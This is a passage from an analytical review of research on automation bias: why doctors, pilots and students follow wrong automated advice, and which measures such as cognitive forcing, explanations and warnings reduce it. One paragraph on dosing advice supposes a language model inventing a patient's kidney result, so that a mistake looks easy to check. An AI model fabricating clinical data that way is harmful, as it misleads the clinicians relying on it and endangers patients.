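Researchers often cite 70 percent as the reliability below which automation stops being useful. Goddard attributes the figure to a 2007 study by Madhavan and describes it as the point below which performance suffers or people stop using the system. Because it comes from one study, it should not serve as a general rule. The break-even point for the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment was roughly 48 percent, and it would be much higher for doctors who are usually right without help.

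A single reliability figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a system makes. If 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, a program that never gives an alert is correct for 98 percent of them but misses all 20 dangerous ones.

Besides calibration, Lee and See use two terms for how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in ability. A doctor who trusts a program that is 60 percent accurate almost as much as one that is 95 percent accurate has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust varies between functions or situations. A doctor with specific trust might accept an ECG machine's heart rate but check its diagnosis of the rhythm.

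### How people learn a system's reliability

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues with 260 Australian undergraduates, excluding 20 who did not seem engaged. The students classified ships in a simulated surveillance task. For each ship, they gave their own answer, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. They then estimated the chance that the automation would be right next time.

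The automation's reliability changed without warning in most conditions. In one experiment, it began at 90 percent, fell to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 ships and then returned to 90 percent. The students' estimates followed these changes but never fully caught up. The most recent results also strongly affected the estimates.

A simple learning model, the delta rule, reproduces this emphasis on recent events. After each recommendation, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

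new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. With *α* = 0.2, one failure lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.72, and five correct recommendations raise it back to about 0.91. If someone instead weighted all past outcomes equally and the automation had been right 90 times out of 100, one more failure would lower their estimate only from 0.90 to 0.89.

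A person who gives equal weight to all their experience with a system judges it more accurately while it stays the same, but is slow to notice when an update has made it worse. Someone with a high learning rate notices the change quickly but also overreacts to chance results. Strickland and colleagues also considered a model that combines slow and fast learning, and uses the fast learning when recent results differ sharply from what the person expected.

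The students learned the right answer after every ship, but doctors often don't get that feedback. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis and never hears what happened to the patient may remember it as another success. If a program is wrong 10 percent of the time, a specialist who notices four in five of its mistakes would think it was right about 92 percent of the time. A beginner who notices one in five would think it was right 98 percent of the time. The people least able to catch mistakes may therefore come to trust the program most, even if they keep careful count.

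A good estimate is also not enough. Skitka's students underestimated the reliability of their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### What expertise protects against

Expertise should help most with commission errors, when a person has examined the evidence and knows enough to see that the advice contradicts it. The very experienced readers of the brain scans had this opportunity because they were judging a mark they could see. The experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment could also see the image, but they were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, so expertise does not always prevent these errors even when people can check the evidence.

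Experience probably protects less against omission errors. Specialists who are used to a reliable system may stop looking for dangers themselves, and then they can't use their expertise to recognise one. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

The groups in most of these comparisons differ in more than experience. Very experienced radiologists are usually older than trainees, learned to read images with different software or none, and may be more confident for reasons unrelated to skill. Those who found the work hardest may also have left the profession. Age and experience may also have opposite effects. In Ho's 2005 study of medication management systems, older participants made more errors, although Goddard suggests that differences in experience might explain this.

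To separate the effect of experience from these other differences, researchers would have to follow the same people as they gained experience. That would take many years for mammography. Experience with a particular system is easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign people to use the system for a week or for six months before it makes its first serious mistake.

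## Workload, time pressure and task complexity

Goddard and colleagues proposed that high workload, complex tasks and time pressure all use up attention, and that people compensate by relying on automated advice. This is a good way to cope when the advice is right, but they have little attention left to notice when it is wrong. Even an experienced doctor may rely too much on software near the end of a busy shift.

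### Mixed evidence on workload

The studies behind this hypothesis vary in strength. Several link workload to complacency, but fewer link it to accepting wrong advice. In 2001, Sarter suggested that severe time pressure could push people towards automated advice. In Prinzel's 2005 study, people with a high potential for complacency monitored automation less well and also reported heavier workloads. Part of the link between workload and poor monitoring may therefore come from differences in who feels overloaded rather than from the amount of work.

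In 2007, Xu found that participants performed better on harder trials, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Goddard and colleagues interpret this to mean that the difficulty made people less complacent and led them to inspect the data more closely. A doctor might similarly skim a routine list of medicines but slow down for a patient with kidney failure and twelve prescriptions. Hard tasks use up attention, but they can also make people more careful, at least while they have time and energy to spare.

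Workload could also affect what people learn about a system. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop tracking how well automation performs and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. A doctor who came to trust a program in a quiet month would then keep trusting it in a busy one, even if an update had made it worse. Participants in the Strickland study had only one task, so it could not test this.

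Evidence on how workload affects people who take back control from automation is also unsettled. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants with a higher workload were less accurate when they returned to manual control of a highly automated task. An earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues did not find this.

### Advice that is hard to check

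If automation bias came only from a shortage of attention, people with a single task and plenty of time should rarely show it. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) looked for such cases in 40 papers, six of them in healthcare, selected from 890. They included only studies whose participants could do the task by hand and check whether the automation was right, so a lack of evidence could not explain the errors. They noted whether participants had several tasks and rated each task's verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to check whether the automation is correct.

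They found automation bias in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, not monitoring, and had high verification complexity.

This gives a different account of why multitasking matters. Verification complexity seems to add up across tasks. An operator who watches one gauge with a marked red zone can check an alarm at a glance. If the same operator also has to steer, answer a radio and watch three more gauges, each check is still easy, but together they may be too much. A doctor who checks a proposed diagnosis has only one task, but comparing symptoms, test results and the patient's history may demand as much as all of the operator's tasks together. Multitasking would then be one of several ways to make checking too demanding.

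Difficult checks also take longer and find fewer faults, so even a sensible person would make fewer of them.

Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo as evidence on task complexity. In the simpler version, participants monitored gauges with marked danger zones. In the more complex version, they saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four types of measurement. They did worse at monitoring in the complex version. But the change also made it harder to tell whether anything had gone wrong, so the result supports Lyell and Coiera's account at least as much as it supports an explanation based on a general shortage of attention.

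The review compares tasks from different experiments, so it can't establish that difficult checks cause automation bias. Diagnosis and monitoring differ in other ways, such as whether the software proposes an answer. Lyell and Coiera also acknowledge that papers reported automation bias inconsistently, and that few gave its statistical significance against a control condition. A stronger test would keep the task the same and change only the amount of checking.

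### Longer lists and interruptions

In an electronic prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, each student completed nine scenarios, which combined three states of the software with three versions of the task: three medicines, three medicines with an interruption, or eight medicines. When the software was wrong, it flagged a safe medicine and missed the dangerous one.

The shorter scenarios contained three medicines and three other facts about the patient, and the longer ones contained eight medicines and nine other facts. A danger could come from a clash between two medicines or between a medicine and another fact. The shorter scenarios therefore had 12 pairs to check and the longer ones had 100, which made checking every pair about eight times as much work.

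The interruption appeared while the student was reading drug information. The student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before returning to the prescriptions.

| Task | Error | Software off | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three medicines | Missed the danger | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| | Left out the safe medicine | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
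| Three medicines, interrupted | Missed the danger | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| | Left out the safe medicine | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight medicines | Missed the danger | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| | Left out the safe medicine | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| All scenarios | Missed the danger | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| | Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Across all scenarios, students missed a danger (an omission error) 28.7 percentage points more often with wrong alerts than with the software off, and left out the safe medicine (a commission error) 56.9 points more often. The paper reports these differences as "28.7% more" and "56.9% more", which readers could mistake for relative increases. In relative terms, omission errors were about 1.6 times as likely with wrong alerts, and commission errors were almost nine times as likely because students rarely made them without an alert.

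Longer lists and interruptions did not make students more susceptible to wrong alerts. None of the differences between the three versions with wrong alerts was statistically significant, and most were in the opposite direction from what the attention hypothesis predicts.

The longer lists were a weak test of the effect of complexity, because the extra medicines hardly made the dangers harder to find. With the software off, students missed 48.3 percent of the dangers on long lists and 45.8 percent on short ones. Lyell and colleagues think the two levels of complexity may have been too similar.

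False alerts were also no harder to check with the longer lists, because the student still had to read one page about one medicine. Lyell and Coiera's account therefore gives no reason to expect more commission errors. Omission errors are a fairer test, because the student now had to find the danger among seven medicines without an alert instead of two. The account predicts more missed dangers, but the experiment found no increase.

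Students seem to have spread about the same amount of checking over more medicines when lists were long. In their later analysis, Lyell and colleagues found that students were about as likely to open the relevant reference page with either list, but those who used the references spent 33.6 percent of their time reading them on short lists and 19.5 percent on long ones. The median times were 2 minutes 45 seconds for short lists and 5 minutes 25 seconds for long ones. These figures suggest roughly one minute of reading in both cases, or about 18 seconds per medicine on short lists and 8 seconds on long ones. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from slightly different sets of scenarios.

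The interruptions may have been too mild to matter. Students could take as long as they wanted to resume their work, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. A doctor who leaves the computer to treat a collapsed patient has neither advantage. The experiment was also designed to detect differences of 25 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

In Goddard's experiment with general practitioners, harder scenarios made doctors' first answers less accurate but had no effect on commission errors. This result could hide a real effect, because doctors have fewer right answers to give up in hard cases. Suppose doctors start out right in 60 of 100 moderate cases and 40 of 100 hard ones, and give up five right answers in each set. The number of errors is the same, but they have lost about 8 percent of their right answers in the moderate cases and 12.5 percent in the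 hard ones.

### Low cognitive load among students who missed dangers

Students found the longer lists more mentally demanding, as intended. But overload does not seem to explain the missed dangers, because the students who missed them reported a lower cognitive load than those who caught them.

Low reported workload may be a result of not checking, so it does not show that a light workload causes omission errors. A student who prescribes eight medicines without opening the reference will find the task easy, because the mental effort people report depends on both what the task demands and how much of it they attempt.

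This complicates Lyell and Coiera's conclusion that automation bias is associated with the cognitive load of a decision. They could still be right if people skip checks because checking is demanding, and then report little effort because they skipped them. But a hospital that looked for automation bias only among staff who felt overloaded would miss these people.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

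The students had no time limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test.

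The experts first judged all the images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged them again with an estimate from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown.

An estimate counted as correct if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 percent, an expert whose first estimate was correct switched to the wrong side of the threshold, in agreement with the AI. The percentage must be higher among cases where the first estimate was correct. The study had no control group, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts at a difficult estimate.

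Experts moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one with the AI in only 29 cases, although the AI reduced their average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both can be true because a small change near the threshold can matter more than a large one elsewhere. If the true figure is 40 percent, an expert who changes an estimate from 60 to 45 becomes much more accurate but was already on the right side. If the true figure is 28 percent, changing an estimate from 27 to 23 adds only four points of error but could change whether the laboratory runs the test.

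Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned correct judgments, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the larger error as more severe automation bias, but with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, chance could easily explain the difference.

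The clearest effect was on how far experts moved towards the AI's estimate. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where a score of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI and 1 means that the expert adopted its estimate. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Professional experience had an effect of similar size in the other direction, since reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale.

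However, the formula ignores the direction of a change. If an expert first says 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and then says 30 percent, the expert has moved away from the AI but still scores 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more between attempts, so the countdown could raise the score even if nobody relied more on the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model that takes direction into account to measure anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have seen. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More variable first estimates could also produce some of this shift, because they would predict the final estimates less well.

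Even a real increase in reliance might be sensible. If two estimates have independent errors, the best average weights each by the inverse of its squared typical error. Suppose the AI was as accurate as an unhurried expert, so that each deserved a weight of 0.5. Without AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, so the best weight for the AI would become

15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²) = 0.56

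This increase of 0.06 is about as large as the one the researchers observed. More worryingly, experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were inaccurate, although less strongly.

Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier studies of time pressure that disagree. When people had less time, they relied on automation more in the study by Rice and colleagues and less in the one by Rieger and Manzey. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in pathology usually comes from a large number of cases, which a countdown may not reproduce.

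### A difficult task, a busy person and a difficult check

Difficult tasks, busy people and hard-to-check advice can each occur without the others, though researchers often group them as high load. Calculating a child's infusion dose by hand is difficult, even though the dose is easy to check against a table. A nurse with six patients is busy even if every task is simple. A doctor with a free afternoon may still struggle to check a program's diagnosis of a rare disease.

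Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, varied the difficulty of a task without adding a second task. Thirty-six students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were easy to classify, and others were near the boundary between the two. The students worked without help, with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, or with one that was right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. They learned the right answer after each shape.

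The aids did not generally make the students more efficient, but their benefits were clearer on the difficult shapes. Difficulty had a weaker effect in a second experiment, where aids of different reliability appeared in random order, which made it harder to learn how much to trust each one. People may therefore need to know that an aid is good before a difficult task leads them to use it more.

These results are weak evidence of how often people follow wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes, which they took as a sign of disengagement. Those students may have been the most prone to automation bias. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a difficult task from the effect of advice that is difficult to check, because students could check the aid only by classifying the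 shape themselves.

Believing that a task is difficult can also increase reliance. Zhang and colleagues describe visual search experiments by Schwark and colleagues in which people used an aid more when the task was labelled difficult, whether or not it was. When tasks labelled difficult also carried higher rewards, people relied more on their own ability. Similarly, a doctor might accept a program's advice on a difficult question if it is minor, but work through it alone if a mistake would be dangerous.

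Of the three explanations for wrong decisions, the best supported is that the advice is hard to check. This explains why people with one task and plenty of time still follow wrong advice, and it fits the finding that students who did not open the relevant reference page made more errors. The support is only moderate, though, because it comes mostly from comparisons between different kinds of task, and the longer prescribing lists did not increase missed dangers as expected.

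Difficult tasks can lead people to use advice more, which is often reasonable, but there is little evidence that difficulty makes them abandon more right answers. The evidence that workload matters is strongest for complacency, where someone with several tasks fails to notice that a system has stopped working. A hospital that reduced its doctors' workload could reasonably expect them to miss fewer such failures, but would have less reason to expect them to reject more wrong diagnoses suggested by the system.

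## Measures tested to reduce automation bias

Goddard and colleagues also looked for measures that an employer or software designer could take, because hospitals can't always lighten a doctor's workload and experience takes years to acquire. Some of these "mitigators" train people or hold them accountable, and others change how advice appears on the screen. Most have been tested in only one or two studies, and much of the evidence comes from aviation.

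These measures can also make people reject good advice, so a fair test has to count both effects.

### Training

According to the 2012 review, training can teach people how often a system fails, so that they know how closely to monitor it. It can also alert them to the danger of wrong advice, so that they check it when they are unsure. The review cites three studies in which training reduced complacency errors, but the results for automation bias conflict. In one study, training seemed to help people recognise wrong advice, but in Mosier and colleagues' 2001 experiment with aircrews, it had no apparent effect.

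This difference is plausible. A simple habit such as opening every ECG tracing would correct complacency, but a doctor who studies the tracing and still defers to the automated label might need better ECG skills.

The content of the training may also matter. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants in Skitka's flight simulation with pairs did better when they learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system than when they were only prompted to verify it. But the 2001 experiment with aircrews also included both kinds of instruction, and Lyell and colleagues list both among the measures that have had little success. So training that helps people in a laboratory may add little for professionals who use automation every day.

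### Exposure to errors

People can also learn about a system's errors by experiencing them. Kupfer and colleagues describe several process-control experiments in which the system made mistakes during training and participants relied on it less in the later test. However, Lyell and colleagues list exposure to failures as another measure that has had little success. Both accounts could be right, because people who check more don't always decide better. In the prescribing experiment, students often missed the danger even after opening the right reference page.

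The effect of exposure may also fade. If people give most weight to recent events, as the students in the ship-classification experiments did, a run of correct advice after the training will restore their trust. Kupfer and colleagues therefore recommend regular reminders, and suggest that designers deliberately insert errors into a system and point them out to users who miss them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organisation monitors whether its staff rely too much on AI.

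A hospital could also use inserted errors to measure how many mistakes its doctors catch, which it can't do with real mistakes because some go unnoticed. Inserted errors would be dangerous in a live prescribing system unless the software reliably withdrew each one before it reached a patient. Doctors might also start to distrust correct advice if they saw too many inserted errors.

The review offers some support for a milder version of this idea. People monitored automation more carefully when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant, and adaptive task allocation, which shifts tasks between the person and the machine, also made them more vigilant. These results concern complacency and don't show that people would be more likely to reject a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

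### Accountability

People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check advice they might otherwise accept. In two studies in the review, participants who were made accountable became more vigilant and showed less automation bias.

In a third study, Mosier's 1997 experiment with professional pilots, by contrast, holding pilots accountable made no difference, but pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. This could mean that accountability works only when people take it seriously. It could also mean that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, in which case the feeling itself might not reduce errors. Even a strong sense of accountability did not prevent every error, since every pilot who saw the false fire message shut down the engine.

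The findings may differ because different kinds of people took part. People with no professional stake in a simulated flight may start to care about the result when a researcher asks them for an explanation. Airline pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so a researcher can add little to their sense of accountability. If this explanation is right, doctors would probably respond more like the pilots.

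The review also cites one study that linked misuse of decision support to negative attitudes and shared norms in the workplace. Goddard and colleagues infer that a better working culture might help. That is a reasonable guess, but the link doesn't show that changing the culture would change how people use the software.

### Warnings and responsibility in a hiring experiment

Kupfer and colleagues tested a warning about errors and a notice about responsibility in the same experiment. Ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, acted as recruiters. They used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and had up to ten minutes per job to select five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who failed an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening applicants'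 individual pages.

One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. A third group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
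| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking but did not lead to significantly better choices. In the first job, warned participants opened almost twice as many detailed pages as the group with basic instructions. In the second, the only significant increases were in their use of transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations, and these transcripts did not reveal the dashboard's mistakes. More checking of the applicants' main pages was associated with better choices in both jobs, but the association was weaker for the transcripts.

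Warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did. Their extra work may explain this, but a recruiter who feels more confident without being more accurate may be harder to correct.

The responsibility notice did not significantly affect checking or choices, even though participants who read it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect the researchers to evaluate them, so a notice adds little. They also cite research in which holding people accountable for how they reached a decision improved performance, but holding them accountable for the outcome did not.

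The experiment could have missed a small benefit from either measure. All the groups chose more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement, and each group had only about 30 people.

### Changing how advice appears

Designers can make advice less prominent. In Berner and Maisiak's study of a diagnostic program, doctors were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when the program displayed it prominently. But making advice less prominent would presumably reduce the influence of correct advice too, so this measure makes most sense for advice that is often wrong. In Singh's 1997 study of complacency, people monitored automation no better when the monitoring task was in the centre of the screen than when it was at the edge.

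Another measure is to show the system's confidence in each piece of advice. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, people relied on a decision aid more appropriately when they saw an updated confidence level with each recommendation than when they had only one overall figure.

Accurate confidence figures for individual cases can help a doctor decide which ones to check. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor has time to check 20. If the doctor knows only the overall figure and picks cases at random, the checks will cover about two of the ten mistakes. Now suppose the program reports 95 percent confidence in 80 cases and 70 percent in the other 20, and both figures are accurate. The first group then contains four mistakes and the second contains six, so a doctor who checks the 20 less certain cases covers six of the ten.

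Confidence figures only help if they are accurate and people use them. If a program reports 95 percent confidence in its worst mistakes, doctors would be less likely to check them. Raees and Papangelis's review of more recent experiments lists displays of AI uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but cites only one study. Displaying confidence still seems worth testing for software that can estimate its own accuracy well.

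A third possibility is to give information instead of commands. A status display describes the problem, while a command display gives the action to take. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in 2001, and their results suggested that imperfect advice led to less automation bias when it came as status information. In a hospital, a status display might report that a patient's kidney function has fallen, while a command display might show an instruction to stop a medicine. The command skips a step in the decision, so a doctor under time pressure may carry it out without considering whether it makes sense.

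The drawback is that the user must do the remaining step. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, earlier work found that explanations without a recommendation most benefited people with a high need for cognition, meaning a willingness to make mental effort that a task doesn't require. A tired doctor might do better with a direct recommendation that is usually right.

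The evidence for reducing the amount of detail on a screen is weaker. In a 2001 study of complacency, Yeh found that too much detail made people less cautious, but a more realistic scene seemed to make them more cautious. In a related test, Kupfer and colleagues gave half of their participants a single score for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose equally well. The researchers recommend the more detailed ratings to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, but their results don't support that advice.

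Designers could also make wrong advice easier to reject. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. The prescribing system that Lyell and colleagues tested had this problem, because users had to give a reason for overriding an alert but not for following one.

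### Deciding before seeing the advice

Withholding the computer's diagnosis until doctors have recorded their own ensures that they have an answer to compare with it. This is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such measures began in fields such as medicine and aviation. Doctors might use a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out", or have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

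*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers but failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

In the ordinary version, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. A comparison group had no AI. The table gives the share of meals for which participants identified the right ingredient to replace.

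| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 8 to 27 percent. This recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points that participants had lost with the ordinary version of the advice, but participants in the forcing condition still did far worse than people with no AI.

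Forcing did not significantly improve accuracy across all the meals, and the likely reason is that participants also rejected more right advice. The paper does not report accuracy for meals where the AI was right, but the other figures imply it. For the forcing group, it is

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

The same calculation gives 0.72 for people who saw the advice at once. Forcing therefore gained 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lost about 5 on the other three-quarters, which nearly cancels out. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, the two effects balance when

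19(1 − *p*) = 5*p*

which gives *p* = 0.79. If people responded in the same way to a more accurate system, forcing would make them less accurate overall. This is a rough estimate, because small changes in the reported averages would move it by several points, and it counts all errors equally.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing versions, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay. They also found that a display reporting the AI's confidence when that confidence was low did no better than the explanation alone.

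### Time, dislike and unequal benefits

Forcing measures take time. A 30-second delay on each prescription would add half an hour to the day of a doctor who writes 60. Having doctors decide before they see the software's advice adds no fixed delay, but they have to do work that the software might have saved. Bengio and colleagues see a similar problem with requiring people to work without AI, since people often delegate tasks to AI because it is convenient.

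Participants in Buçinca's experiment found the versions with cognitive forcing significantly more complex, but they did not find the task more difficult. The differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently were small and not statistically significant. These ratings are milder than the dislike of forcing that researchers often report. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, for example, describes the most effective measures as often seeming frustrating, complex or cumbersome to users.

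The evidence of a conflict is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This could reflect differences between people as much as differences between designs, because someone who trusts an AI is more likely to follow its mistakes whichever design they use. Hospitals should still expect some resistance, because doctors who face delays every day have more reason to object to them than online workers who spend 15 minutes on a task.

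Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly increased the share of participants with a high need for cognition (an appetite for mental effort) who found both the right ingredient and the best substitute, from 2 to 11 percent. Among those with a low need for cognition, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent in the high group and from 9 to 26 percent in the low group. So participants with a low need for cognition could still notice the AI's mistake, but they seem to have gained less on the harder task of finding the best substitute.

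### Later tests of cognitive forcing

Forcing measures have had mixed results in other settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This failure matters more for medicine than the success with pictures of meals, because psychiatric risk is hard to judge, and making people think longer won't help much if they still can't find the right answer.

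Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved reliance, but they cite only one study for it in their summary of results, so their conclusion adds little independent support.

Experiments that record people's answers before and after advice also test this remedy indirectly, because participants decide for themselves before they see the advice. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model's answer differed from theirs, and Goddard's general practitioners probably did much the same. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have prevented even larger losses, but the losses that remained were clearly serious.

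### Explanations that make checking easier

Users might spot faulty reasoning if a program explains its advice. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, included in the review, people relied on a system more appropriately when they knew how it reached its decisions. Later experiments have been less encouraging. In Buçinca's experiment, participants who saw an explanation with wrong advice identified the right ingredient in only 8 percent of cases.

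Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the system is competent, instead of evaluating the explanation, and so are more likely to accept the advice. The citations in the dermatology study may have had this effect.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to accept the advice, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easier, but not if it takes as long to check as the task itself, because people then have no new reason to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations in five studies with 731 participants reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem.

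This account fits the rule for when a check is worth the effort. Suppose a program recommends half the usual dose of a medicine. If it adds that similar patients received the same dose, the doctor still has to look up everything needed to check the advice, but if it shows the patient's kidney result beside the relevant line of the dosing table, the doctor can compare the two in seconds. Showing them helps only if the result comes from the patient's record and the line comes from the dosing reference. If a language model invented the kidney result, the advice would look easy to check, but the invented result would hide the mistake.

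*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether partial explanations, which were meant to make people work out the rest, reduce over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions. In the study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestions came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In these tasks at least, helping people check the suggestions worked better than making them do some of the work themselves.

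Raees and Papangelis report that two common kinds of explanation had no effect on appropriate reliance. One lists the features that influenced the AI, and the other gives examples similar to the current case. Neither necessarily helps users quickly tell whether the advice is right. For example, a list of features may accurately describe why a program misdiagnosed a patient but give the doctor no reason to doubt the diagnosis.

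### Whether interventions have achieved little

In 2017, Lyell and colleagues wrote that interventions against automation bias had achieved little success. They cited studies of accountability, performance feedback, the effect of context on a system's reliability, training, prompts and exposure to failures. Their assessment was fair for measures that rely on telling people to be careful, but too pessimistic about some of the others.

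One of the studies Lyell and colleagues cite is *Accountability and automation bias*, a 2000 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Kupfer and colleagues describe a success in what appears to be the same work. They report that people who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked more and made better decisions. Lyell and colleagues also don't cite the studies by McGuirl and Sarter or by Sarter and Schroeder, in which changes to the display helped.

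In one later, well-controlled experiment, cognitive forcing helped people do substantially better when the advice was wrong, but it did not make them more accurate overall. It also failed in the psychiatric experiment. Explanations that make advice easier to check have better support, though most of that evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, such as finding the shortest path. Doctors often cannot confirm a diagnosis as quickly as people can check those answers.

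### Awareness and the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to provide high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people who oversee them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it.

The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

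The evidence that warning people about software errors is enough to prevent mistakes is weak. Skitka's students and the students in the prescribing experiment were warned that the software could be wrong, but both groups still followed about two-thirds of its wrong advice. Neither experiment had an unwarned group, so they can't show whether the warnings helped. The hiring experiment did have one, and its warning led participants to check more but didn't significantly improve their choices.

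Warnings raised physicians' scores in the 2026 trial with ChatGPT, which is the most encouraging result for them. The benefit could be small, but the trial is a good reason not to dismiss warnings altogether. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which forcing functions at the moment of decision improved doctors' diagnoses more than teaching them about biases did.

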